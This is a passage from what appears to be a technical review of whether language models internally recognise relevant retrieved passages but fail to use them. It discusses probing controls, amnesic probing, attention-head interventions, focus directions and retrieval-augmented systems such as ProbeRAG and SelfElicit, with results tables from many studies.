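If a model scores 20 with no evidence, 80 with the supporting passages alone and 50 with everything in the prompt, it gets half the possible benefit. Distraction can't explain the 20 points it misses even with the passages alone. The measure makes sense only when the supporting passages help, and Xia stresses that it describes behaviour, not hidden computation.

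Adding a relevance probe, and a check on where the wrong answer came from, would sort most individual failures. The table covers cases where the model answers wrongly with all the passages in its prompt:

| Answer with the relevant passage alone | Probe with all passages | Source of the wrong answer | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Any result | Any source | Reading error |
| Right | Misses the relevant passage | Any source | No recognition detected |
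| Right | Picks the relevant passage | The relevant passage | Reading error caused by the other text |
| Right | Picks the relevant passage | Another passage or memory | Recognition–use gap |

None of these studies made all the checks on the same questions, so the share of wrong answers in ordinary RAG that are recognition–use gaps is unknown. It can also be hard to tell where an answer came from, because a citation may be wrong and the same false answer may be in both a passage and the model's memory. Changing or removing the suspected passage and asking again would be a better check than trusting the citation.

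## Does a successful probe show that the model knows?

When a probe finds the relevant passage, the hidden states must contain enough information to find it. But so does the prompt, since a careful reader could work out from the text alone which passage answers the question, and nobody would conclude that the prompt knows. It takes more evidence to say that the model knows. Five tests, roughly in order of difficulty, would supply much of it:

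1. The probe works on questions that were not in its training data.
2. The probe beats surface cues, such as the number of words that the question and passage share, or the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that search systems use to compare texts by topic).
3. The probe works on questions that the model answers wrongly.
4. A probe on another model reading the same text does not do just as well.
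5. Changing the signal inside the model changes the answer.

The table shows how some of the main studies of passage relevance do on these tests. "Open" means the study's results don't settle the matter.

| Study | Unseen questions | Beats surface cues | Works on wrong answers | Specific to the model | Changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, key–value pairs | Yes | No | Yes | Open | Open |
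| Lu and colleagues, documents | Yes | Open | For some | Open | Open |
| Bernardelle and colleagues | Yes | Open | Open | Probably not | Open |
| Lavi and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Open | Open | Partly |

None of them passes all five.

### Control tasks and surface cues

Probes are trained on labels, so a probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, using little information from the model's hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict random tags, which they created by assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and using that tag for the word in every sentence.

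Suppose "bridge" draws tag 12. It then gets tag 12 both in "the bridge fell" and in "to bridge a gap", although it is a noun in one and a verb in the other. The tags are arbitrary, so ELMo can't have learned them. A probe can predict them in new sentences only by recognising the word and memorising its number. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

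| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, and it learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. This is a good argument for linear probes, although even the linear one learned most of the random tags. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random tags, can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Relevance studies that choose the layer with the highest probe accuracy could therefore be choosing the one where memorising is easiest.

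Control tasks are harder to design for relevance. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A word like "bridge" recurs, but most question–passage pairs occur only once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task simply as random labels for the inputs. If every question–passage pair got its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of unseen pairs. Every probe would therefore score at chance on the control task, and subtracting that score would add no information.

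The random labels in a control have to follow something that recurs, which in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a hidden state's position in the model's written reasoning. The probes predict which of these states will recover the right answer when the researchers patch them in. States at earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat probes trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, which shows that they detect more than position.

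The passage could play the same role for relevance. The Tay Bridge passage is a near miss for the Forth Bridge question but relevant to a question about who designed the first Tay Bridge. If every passage in the test set appeared equally often with a question it answers and a question it doesn't, a probe that ignored the question would be right half the time. Any accuracy above that would have to come from comparing the passage with the question.

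That comparison could still be shallow. In the key–value task, an ordinary text search finds the requested key every time, so no probe could do better. This is hardly a fault in the probes, because relevance in that task is only a matching string. But the near-perfect scores therefore show only that the model finds the match, not that it can judge whether a document answers a question.

The document task is a better test of that, because the other documents were almost relevant. Embedding similarity probably does poorly at picking out the relevant document there, but without its score on the same prompts, it is hard to tell how much the probe adds. Lavi and colleagues get partial credit in the table because two of their question sets used passages similar to the relevant ones. On the related task of checking whether an answer is supported, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes did only slightly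 better than a small text classifier.

Belinkov describes two other useful comparisons. One is to train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Several studies have found that probes can score fairly well even on these copies, so the score on the real model needs to be clearly higher. The other is to train a separate model to predict the property directly from the text, to estimate the best possible score.

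### Wrong answers and the signal behind them

A relevance probe can also do well by detecting which passage the model is about to answer from. If the model takes its answer from the seventh document, its hidden state probably reflects that document. When the answer is right, the seventh document is usually the relevant one, so the probe is scored as correct. When the answer is wrong, the same probe would identify the distracting passage. The probe's accuracy therefore needs to be measured separately on the questions the model answers wrongly. Lu and colleagues' averages give only a minimum for that accuracy.

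The best evidence that a probe can succeed where the model fails comes from questions asked without a passage. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct from the hidden states of the answer's tokens. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer, including some where it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Using the probe made little difference on questions the model already mostly answered correctly.

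So the probe was not just reproducing the model's top answer. But its task was easier than the model's, because it only had to evaluate finished answers one by one. It could pick the right answer only if the model had produced it at least once in 30 attempts.

Those probes were also specialised. Orgad and colleagues trained them on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than guessing, but rarely better than a simple score calculated from the model's output values for the answer's tokens. This was despite a lenient measure that counted a signal as transferring even if it pointed the wrong way on the new dataset. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. They conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness and no general one. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues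 (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found a related weakness in two open models. Earlier findings about truthfulness held up only partly and were hard to extend to text the models had generated themselves.

Probes for relevance may generalise better. Luo and colleagues' direction for answerability lost little accuracy on other question sets. But the task in every set was to judge whether a passage contains the answer, and this similarity seems to matter. A probe trained on web searches could still fail on other material, such as legal documents, where relevance depends on different things.

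These probes may not detect correctness at all. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject, whether or not the result is true. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a learned association between the two names, much as it would if it correctly said Honolulu. A model that invents a birthplace for someone it learned nothing about has no such association to recall.

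To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the output changed. If it changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated with the subject. They then trained separate probes to tell each type of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROCs for probes on the last token:

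| Type of error | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Not associated with the subject | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Associated with the subject | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The high scores in the first row are partly a result of how the errors were sorted. Errors went into that group because the model had made little use of the subject, so their hidden states would be expected to differ from those of correct answers. The second row is more informative. A probe does not easily distinguish an associated error from a correct answer, but its score of 0.69 is still well above chance, so the hidden states contain some sign that the answer is wrong.

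Cheang and colleagues found the same contrast when they tried to remove the errors through training. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, Llama refused to answer 82 per cent of new questions of that type, but it also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly. After the same training on associated errors, it refused only 33 per cent of new questions of that type.

These experiments involved no passages, but a persuasive near miss could cause the same problem. The Tay Bridge passage names a plausible engineer, and the model's internal state when it has found a plausible answer may closely resemble its state when it has found the right one. Yeh and Li report that, on questions the models could already answer, a relevant passage usually made the response significantly more probable, so a relevance probe trained on such prompts might have learned to detect confidence.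 One could check by testing whether the probe distinguishes relevant passages from near misses that produced equally confident wrong answers.

### Another model reading the same text

If a different model's hidden states predicted the same thing equally well, the probe's success would probably reflect the text more than the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made this comparison for answer correctness. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B factual and maths questions without passages, then trained probes to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. One probe used Llama's own hidden states at the end of the question, and the others used the hidden states of Qwen, Gemma and an embedding model reading the same question. They then did the same for Qwen's and Gemma's answers.

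Over all questions, Llama's and Qwen's own states predicted their success no better than the best alternative did. Gemma's states had an advantage of about 0.02 in AUROC on factual questions, but they were also particularly good at predicting the other models' success, so Gemma may represent questions better. Much of the signal on factual questions came from familiar names and nouns, as one would expect if the probes were largely detecting how hard a question looks.

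However, the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions. Anything in Gemma's states that reflects Gemma's chances of success will therefore usually predict Llama's success too, which could hide any information that Llama's states hold about Llama alone. So Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows the results on TriviaQA, averaged over layers. The last column gives rough AUROC values for each model's own probe, estimated from their percentages for how much of the remaining gap each model closed.

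| Model | Advantage of its own states, all questions | Advantage where the models disagree | AUROC of its own probe where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | about 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | about 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | about 0.57 |

On the questions where they disagreed, each model's own states did better on all three factual datasets. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and appeared from about layer 10 to 15 onwards. On maths questions there was no consistent advantage at any layer. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models hold private information about whether they will recall a fact, but not about whether they will solve a maths problem.

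The advantage is real but of little practical use. A probe with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.57 is close to guessing, and even at the best layer the implied values only reach about 0.53 to 0.59 across the factual datasets. Part of the advantage also comes from the selection of questions, which makes the other model's probe worse. If Gemma's states reflect Gemma's own chances of answering correctly, they will favour the wrong prediction for Llama, because the selected questions are those where the two models' results differed. The advantage still requires some information specific to one of the models, but its size doesn't measure how much a model knows about itself.

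Whether a passage answers a question is a fact about the two texts, so any competent reader should be able to detect it, whereas whether Llama will answer correctly is a fact about Llama. The probes on Bernardelle and colleagues' six models had nearly equal scores under the lenient cut-off, which fits this. If Qwen's states reveal the relevant passage as well as Llama's do, it doesn't follow that Llama missed it, because both models can recognise the same passage.

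Comparing how well each model's relevance signal predicts its errors would be more useful. Suppose a weak relevance signal in Llama went with wrong answers from Llama but not from Qwen. That would suggest that the signal helps determine Llama's answers. It would also mean that many of Llama's errors came from weak recognition and so were not cases of the recognition–use gap.

### Removing the signal

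A model need not use the information a probe finds, so a probe's success can be misleading. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so knowing it could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict that property from the trained model's hidden states.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly by deleting a property from the hidden states and watching the output. They train a linear probe for the property, which gives a direction $w$. If $w$ has length 1, they can remove everything that lies along it:

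$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

This probe no longer works on $h'$, but another one might, so they train a new probe and remove its direction too. They repeat this until no linear probe does meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. If this makes the model's predictions worse than removing the same number of random directions does, the property probably mattered.

They applied this to the final hidden states of BERT, an older Google model that predicts words from the text around them. Removing information about coarse parts of speech cut its accuracy at predicting words from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7. A probe could also tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 for always guessing the more common label, but after the researchers removed this information, BERT's accuracy went from 94.0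 to 94.2 per cent. Across the six properties they studied, the probe's accuracy had no clear relation to how much removing the property affected BERT's predictions.

This is the standard example of information that is decodable but unused. Its weakness is that BERT could see the word it was supposed to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the starts of phrases lowered its score by 0.8 points and removing the ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. So BERT may make a little use of phrase boundaries when it has to work out a hidden word. Elazar and colleagues also point out that the model might use them in a layer before the one where they were removed.

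The deletion can also do too much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the study with two more precise methods. The table shows BERT's accuracy, originally 94.1 per cent, after they removed information about grammatical relations, such as which word is the subject of a verb:

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removing grammatical relations (%) | Accuracy after removing random directions (%) |
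|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes (the original method) | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |

With the original method, removing random directions did even more harm than removing the grammatical ones. This is unsurprising, since the method removed 779 overlapping directions and BERT's hidden states have only 768 numbers. The newer methods show that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the loss is 7 to 15 points, not about 85 as the original method suggests. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries.

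On the Forth Bridge prompt, this kind of test would involve removing the relevance signal from the hidden states and checking whether the model still answered "Fowler and Baker". No published study seems to have done this for relevant passages competing with near misses. Lavi and colleagues did the reverse by adding their direction to the hidden state to make the model abstain more. That is some evidence of a causal link, but they kept the direction because it had this effect. A model that abstains more often is also not necessarily better at choosing between two passages.

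### If the model doesn't use the signal

If someone removed the relevance signal and the answers stayed the same, the result would be consistent with a recognition–use gap, in which the model has the information but its answer doesn't reflect it. A sceptic would take the result as proof that the probe had found something irrelevant to the model. But it makes little sense to reject the claim of a gap because the model doesn't use the information, since that is part of the claim.

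I think this reply is right, though limited, because the definition of the gap doesn't depend on a causal test. A removal test can also fail even if the model normally relies on the signal. The model may hold the same information in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or at other token positions, so deleting the signal at the last prompt token might make no difference.

But the reply can be taken too far. If an unused signal always counts as recognition, then so does any accidental by-product that a probe can find, like the useless property in the experiment by Ravichander and colleagues. It would be misleading to say that the model knows the passage is relevant if the signal never affects what the model does. The evidence from surface cues, wrong answers and other models helps, but it can't settle whether the signal is connected to the model's behaviour.

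The most helpful test would be to remove the signal and look separately at the questions the model had answered correctly and those it had answered wrongly. If removing the signal made the model fail on many of the first group but changed almost nothing in the second, that would suggest the model can use the signal but sometimes doesn't. This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by failing to act on something one knows. If removing the signal made no difference to either group, and strengthening it didn't help, it would be fair to call the information decodable but not known.

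## Can the relevance signal be made to govern the answer?

Strengthening a model's attention to the relevant passage can greatly improve its answers if someone labels that passage in advance. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this with Llama-3.2-3B in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*. Without labels, they recovered about a quarter of the gain.

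### The heads that read the relevant passage

Zhu and colleagues used the Natural Questions set from *Lost in the Middle*, with one relevant passage among 20. They used half of the questions to find the important attention heads and the other half for testing. For each head, they measured the attention on the relevant passage $C$ while the model wrote its response $R$:

$$S_C = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\,\sum_{j \in C} W_{ij}$$

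Here $W_{ij}$ is the attention weight from response token $i$ to prompt token $j$. A score of 0.2 means a fifth of the head's attention went to the passage. Only 2 of the model's 672 heads averaged more than 0.2, and only 37 averaged more than 0.1. Zhu and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads contextual heads. Most are in the middle and later layers.

The table shows the top head's average weights. The "wrong" row covers only questions the model answered correctly when given only the relevant passage, which excludes most ordinary reading errors.

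| Case | Relevant passage | Strongest irrelevant passage | All 19 irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passages, answer right | 0.290 | 0.125 | 0.437 |
| 20 passages, answer wrong | 0.106 | 0.202 | 0.612 |
| Relevant passage alone | 0.555 | – | – |

When the answer is wrong, the relevant passage gets about half as much attention as the strongest irrelevant one. The next four heads show the same pattern. But the 19 irrelevant passages average only 0.032 each in the first head, so the relevant passage still gets more than three times as much attention as the average irrelevant one.

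These weights are measured while the model writes its answer, and a model that copies a name from a near miss has to attend to that near miss. The low weight on the relevant passage could therefore be a result of the wrong choice rather than its cause. To test this, Zhu and colleagues changed the weights.

### Raising the attention by hand

They used a formula called split-softmax. Let $\pi$ be a head's total weight on the relevant passage for one response token. The new weights are

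$$W'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^{\tau}}{\pi}\,W_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ is in the relevant passage} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^{\tau}}{1-\pi}\,W_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The passage's total weight $\pi$ becomes $\pi^{\tau}$, and the other weights are scaled in proportion so that all the weights still add up to 1. With $\tau = 0.3$, a weight of 0.1 rises to $0.1^{0.3} \approx 0.50$. With $\tau = 0.1$, it would rise to about 0.79, and with $\tau$ above 1, it would fall.

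With all 20 passages in the prompt and no intervention, 59 per cent of the model's answers matched an accepted answer. Raising the attention in the top 20 contextual heads increased this to 91.6 per cent. Lowering it reduced accuracy to 32.0 per cent, close to the 27.6 per cent the model scored with no relevant passage. Changing a similar number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. So about 3 per cent of the heads largely determine whether the relevant passage affects the answer.

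The 91.6 per cent also exceeds the model's 84.7 per cent with the relevant passage alone, so the intervention does more than remove distraction. It makes the heads attend to the passage more strongly than they would if it were alone in the prompt. An exponent of 0.1 raises the top head's overall average from 0.209 to about 0.86, compared with 0.555 when the passage is alone. Some of the gain probably comes from correcting errors that the model makes even without distracting passages.

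Zhu and colleagues did not test what would happen if a probe supplied the label, but their figures suggest how good the probe would need to be. Suppose it picks the right passage with probability $p$, and that a wrong pick does as much damage as suppressing the relevant passage. Then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.916\,p + 0.320\,(1-p)$$

The probe would have to be right about 45 per cent of the time to match the unmodified model's accuracy. If it were right 80 per cent of the time, accuracy would be about 80 per cent. This assumes that the probe's errors are spread evenly over the questions. If it mostly failed on questions that the model gets wrong anyway, it would do less harm.

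### Focus directions

Focus directions are an attempt to do without the label. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each earlier token. Zhu and colleagues learned one vector to add to a head's queries and another to add to its keys:

$$W_{ij} \propto \exp\left(\frac{(q_i + \alpha d_Q)\cdot(k_j + \alpha d_K)}{\sqrt{F}}\right)$$

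Here $q_i$ is the query for token $i$, $k_j$ is the key for token $j$, $F$ is the length of each vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The head rescales the results so that its weights sum to 1. Training adjusts $d_Q$ and $d_K$ to maximise the head's attention to the relevant passage. The same two vectors then apply to every new question.

Setting the strength $\alpha$ to 0.3 in the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59.4 to 67.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues warn against comparing this strictly with the labelled result, because some of the "irrelevant" passages contain a reasonable answer that the scoring counts as wrong. With $\alpha = 1$, the strongest irrelevant passage got about as much attention as the relevant one, and accuracy fell to 45.8 per cent.

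Most of the added attention came from the attention sink, the first few tokens of the prompt, where heads put surplus weight. With $\alpha = 0.2$ in the top five heads, the top head's weight on the relevant passage rose from 0.21 to 0.31. Its weight on the sink fell from 0.11 to 0.03, while its total weight on the irrelevant passages barely changed. In some other heads, the irrelevant passages also gained a little weight.

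### Better selection or just more reading?

Focus directions may not draw out a relevance signal. Zhu and colleagues trained the vectors on prompts that contained only the relevant passage, so a vector that moved attention from the sink to any document would have done just as well in training.

The algebra points the same way. For a query $q$ and the key $k_j$ of a passage token, the new score before scaling is

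$$(q + \alpha d_Q)\cdot(k_j + \alpha d_K) = q\cdot k_j + \alpha\, d_Q\cdot k_j + \alpha\, q\cdot d_K + \alpha^2\, d_Q\cdot d_K$$

Only the first term compares the question with the passage, and the intervention leaves it unchanged. The second term depends on the passage alone, because the question comes after the passages in these prompts and so can't affect the passages' keys. The last two don't depend on the passage's content. Position encoding complicates the details but adds no new comparison. A focus direction therefore can't directly improve a head's ability to match the question to the right passage, although changes in one layer may improve it in later layers.

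The extra attention went disproportionately to the relevant passage, whose share of the top head's attention to passages rose from 29 to 38 per cent. Better selection could explain this rise, but so could the answers that changed from wrong to right, because the head attends more to the relevant passage when the model is writing a right answer. The safest reading is that these heads already compute some match between question and passage, and that focus directions give that match more influence on the answer.

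Results on ordinary RAG tasks are weak. Zhu and colleagues applied the directions at about 32,000 tokens on HELMET, a benchmark for long prompts. Llama's average RAG score fell from 63.0 to 62.1 with 10 heads and to 60.3 with 20. With 10 heads, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.7 to 58.8 and Ministral-8B from 63.6 to 63.9. The paper reports that a positive or negative direction improved 34 of 48 averages across models, task types and two prompt lengths. But this count uses the best of four interventions for each average. If none of the interventions had any real effect, the best of the four would still beat the baseline about four times in five, or for about 38 of the 48 averages.

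One of the clearer gains came on a task of sorting questions by type, where a focus direction raised the instruction-tuned Llama's accuracy from 69 to 75 per cent. On this task the model had been putting unusually little attention on the documents or examples in its prompt, with 0.535 of its attention going to the sink, compared with an average of 0.297 over all tasks. One would expect this gain if focus directions mainly increase the model's attention to that material.

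### Scoring every passage in one pass

Another approach is to read the relevance signal from the model and use it to decide which passages to keep. Yuhengli77's *Decode-Free Information Extraction* puts the question and ten Wikipedia paragraphs into one prompt for Qwen3-0.6B, with a marker token after each paragraph. The model processes the prompt once and generates no text. A linear classifier then labels each paragraph from the hidden state at its marker, which can reflect the question and all the earlier paragraphs.

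The test used 7,345 HotpotQA questions, each with two relevant paragraphs and eight distracting ones. With the language model unchanged, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.675. Calling every paragraph relevant would give 0.33. An embedding model scored 0.519, and a reranker that reads the question with one paragraph at a time scored 0.578, but unlike the classifier, neither was trained on HotpotQA. A reranker trained for HotpotQA scored 0.782. So an unchanged small model can partly distinguish relevant passages from distracting ones, but a specialised reranker does it better.

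Light fine-tuning of the language model raised the F1 to 0.884, well above the specialised reranker. But the fine-tuned model's hidden states reflect a skill it was taught, so the score is no longer evidence about what the original model recognised. The project also measured only paragraph selection, so it doesn't show whether the selections lead to better answers.

### Building the relevance score into attention

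Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Making RALM Robust to Irrelevant Contexts via Layer Knowledge Guided Attention*, did measure answers. (A RALM is a retrieval-augmented language model.) At each layer $\ell$, their system takes the hidden states at the end of the question and of each passage. Small trained components compare them and give passage $i$ a relevance score $r_i$ and a confidence score $c_i$. The system also computes $H_i$, which is high when the passage's last token spreads its attention widely over the passage. It combines these into one weight:

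$$\alpha_i^{\ell} = \beta \,\log(1+H_i)\,\log(1+r_i)\,\log(1+c_i) + (1-\beta)\,\alpha_i^{\ell-1}$$

The constant $\beta$ balances the current layer against the ones below. The weight $\alpha_i^{\ell}$ scales the attention from the question to passage $i$, but only in the roughly 6 per cent of heads that concentrate on the middle of the prompt. Passages can't attend to one another. Training uses both relevance labels and correct answers, and it adjusts the language model too.

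The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 18.7 | 16.5 | 22.1 |
| Retrieved passages | 30.9 | 26.0 | 34.9 |
| Retrieved passages and ordinary fine-tuning | 35.7 | 28.9 | 37.1 |
| New system, with scores from an outside reranker | 50.6 | 39.5 | 52.5 |
| New system, with scores from its own layers | 55.3 | 43.1 | 57.2 |

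The full system beats ordinary fine-tuning by 14 to 20 points. It is about level with RankRAG (which scored 54.2, 42.7 and 59.9), an earlier system that trains one model both to rank passages and to answer. The version with an outside reranker gets about three quarters of the gain over fine-tuning, so most of the benefit seems to come from making attention follow a reasonable relevance score. Taking that score from the model's own layers instead adds another 4 or 5 points.

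Shi and colleagues also replaced all 50 retrieved passages with irrelevant ones. Their system's accuracy on what appears to be the Natural Questions benchmark fell from 61.0 to 42.7 per cent, while RankRAG's fell from 54.2 to 15.6. The 61.0 matches the score of their system's 70-billion-parameter Llama version. Without their training, the same Llama model scored 21.8 when given no passages. Ignoring irrelevant text can't explain a score of 42.7, so either the training improved the model's recall of facts or some of the replacement passages were useful.

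### ProbeRAG and conflicts with memory

ProbeRAG, a system described by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, uses a probe's output directly in the prompt. The probe looks for conflict with the model's parametric knowledge instead of relevance. The system works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o breaks the retrieved text into single statements. A separate embedding model compares each one with the question, and the system keeps the most similar.
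2. The language model processes each remaining statement, and the probe predicts from its hidden state whether the statement contradicts what the model learned in training. The system puts tags around the statements that do.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer correctly while attending to the tagged statements.

The training objective in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

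where the second term falls as later tokens give more attention to the tagged text.

Two of the three test sets in the table are designed so that the passages contradict the model's knowledge, and the expected answer is the one in the passage. The third, a version of SQuAD, also includes factual conflicts. CANOE is a rival method that uses reinforcement learning to make models follow their passages. The scores are the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that exactly match the expected answer.

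| Method | FaithEval | ConFiQA, several conflicts | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt, no other help | 53.1 | 22.5 | 46.0 |
| CANOE | 56.3 | 74.2 | 49.7 |
| ProbeRAG without its probe | 47.6 | 79.3 | 44.1 |
| ProbeRAG | 64.4 | 87.7 | 53.3 |

On ConFiQA, the probe accounts for only 8.4 of the 65.2 points gained. Both trained methods learned from other ConFiQA questions, and most of the improvement probably comes from learning that the passage is always right. The probe matters more on FaithEval, where ProbeRAG without the probe does worse than the unmodified model.

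The best evidence that the probe's information affects the answers comes from varying its quality. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports word-overlap scores of 61.7 with no probe, 60.3 with a random one, 65.7 with one that was 56.4 per cent accurate, and 74.4 with the standard one, which was 86.7 per cent accurate. As $\lambda$ increased, attention to the tagged statements kept rising, but answer accuracy peaked when $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.3. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) suggests that training a model to suppress irrelevant text has a related problem, because the same adjustment applies to all tokens and can distort the balance of attention among the relevant ones.

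ProbeRAG would not solve the Forth Bridge problem. The statement that Thomas Bouch designed the first Tay Bridge is true, so a conflict probe should not flag it, and the embedding model might well keep it because it resembles the question. A false statement about the Forth Bridge would have even more influence, since the system would tag it and direct extra attention to it.

### Asking the model to find the evidence first

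All these systems need access to a model's internals, and several need training. A much simpler remedy is to ask the model to copy out the relevant sentences before it answers. Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025) compared this with SelfElicit, a method that reads the model's attention. SelfElicit generates one token, averages the attention to each sentence over the upper half of the layers, and selects every sentence that scores at least half as high as the top one. It then puts markers around those sentences in the text and asks the question again. In the copying method, the model picks the sentences itself, and the second prompt marks them in the same way.

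The table gives the percentage of correct answers on HotpotQA:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 58.9 | 71.8 | 65.2 | 71.8 |
| Asking for step-by-step thinking | 60.4 | 72.4 | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| Copying out the evidence first | 66.3 | 73.4 | 64.7 | 71.3 |
| Marking what attention selects | 68.5 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 73.3 |

Copying captured most of the gain for the smaller Llama model but did not improve the Qwen models' results. Attention-based marking beat copying for all four models, by 2.0 to 4.4 points. It was also much faster. Averaged over four question sets, Llama-3.1-8B took 224 milliseconds to answer directly, 264 with SelfElicit and 1,672 with copying. Here the internal signal appears to be a better guide than the model's stated choice of evidence.

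Marking the right sentences is a fairly weak way to influence the answer, though. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues varied the layers they used to select sentences. With the lowest quarter of the layers, they ranked the evidence barely above chance (AUROC 0.59), and 61.9 per cent of answers were correct. Using the upper half raised the AUROC to 0.92 but accuracy to only 64.9 per cent. When distracting text made the passages about 15 times as long, SelfElicit still beat asking directly, but its accuracy fell even though it marked mostly relevant text. The model evidently still failed to use some of the marked evidence.

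A stronger version of the copying remedy removes the rest of the text. Du and colleagues found that their models could recite a problem from a long prompt but not solve it. They therefore have the model recite the evidence and then answer from a new, shorter prompt, which leaves out any evidence the model failed to recite. *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (2026) warns that such methods can lose the links between facts and that they depend on how well the model follows the instruction to extract evidence.

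The model can also select whole documents. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked five models to rate each retrieved document's relevance from 0 to 5, then answer from the five highest-rated documents. On 237 questions with conflicting web results, Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 69.6 to 76.4 per cent and Qwen3-8B's from 70.0 to 73.8, but Mistral-7B's fell from 65.8 to 63.7. On Natural Questions, all five models gained between 1.2 and 4.4 points. Averaging three ratings per document did not reliably improve on using one.

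Rating documents first helps mainly by letting useful ones into the prompt and keeping bad ones out. When only three documents fitted, it raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on the conflicting web results by 11.4 points. When ten fitted, which was nearly all of them, it raised the score by 2.1 points. So rating does little to help a model choose among passages that are already in its prompt.

### Reasoning models

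The relevance ratings also helped a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers and might therefore be expected to select the evidence without help. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the five models in Lee and colleagues' study, gained 2.6 points on the web results and 4.4 on Natural Questions.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added a synthetic near miss to each question and compared several remedies. One was a prompt format designed to help models find information in a large set of documents. Another was fine-tuning on examples with distracting text. They also tried reinforcement learning, first with a reward for right answers, and then with an added reward when the model copied or paraphrased the helpful information before answering. The paper concludes that prompting rarely helps, based on an average that includes maths, social bias and tool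 use. The table instead averages only its three retrieval question sets, with near misses in the prompt:

| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reward for right answers | Reward for answers and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.4 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |

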